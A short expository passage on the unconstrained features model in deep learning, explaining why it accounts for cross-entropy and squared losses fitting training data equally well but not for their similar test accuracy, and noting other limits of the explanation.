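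The unconstrained features model explains why both losses can fit the training data equally well, but it cannot by itself explain why they often reach similar test accuracy, because it contains no inputs. It describes where a network should place its training examples but doesn't determine where the network will place a new one. Two networks with identical training features could classify every test image differently. Similar test accuracy must therefore also depend on the architecture, the data and the path that training takes.

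The explanation also does not cover networks that remain far from fitting their training data, such as Hui and Belkin's EfficientNet. Zhou, You and colleagues limit their claim to accuracy and leave robustness and transfer to future work. Equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how well they transfer.
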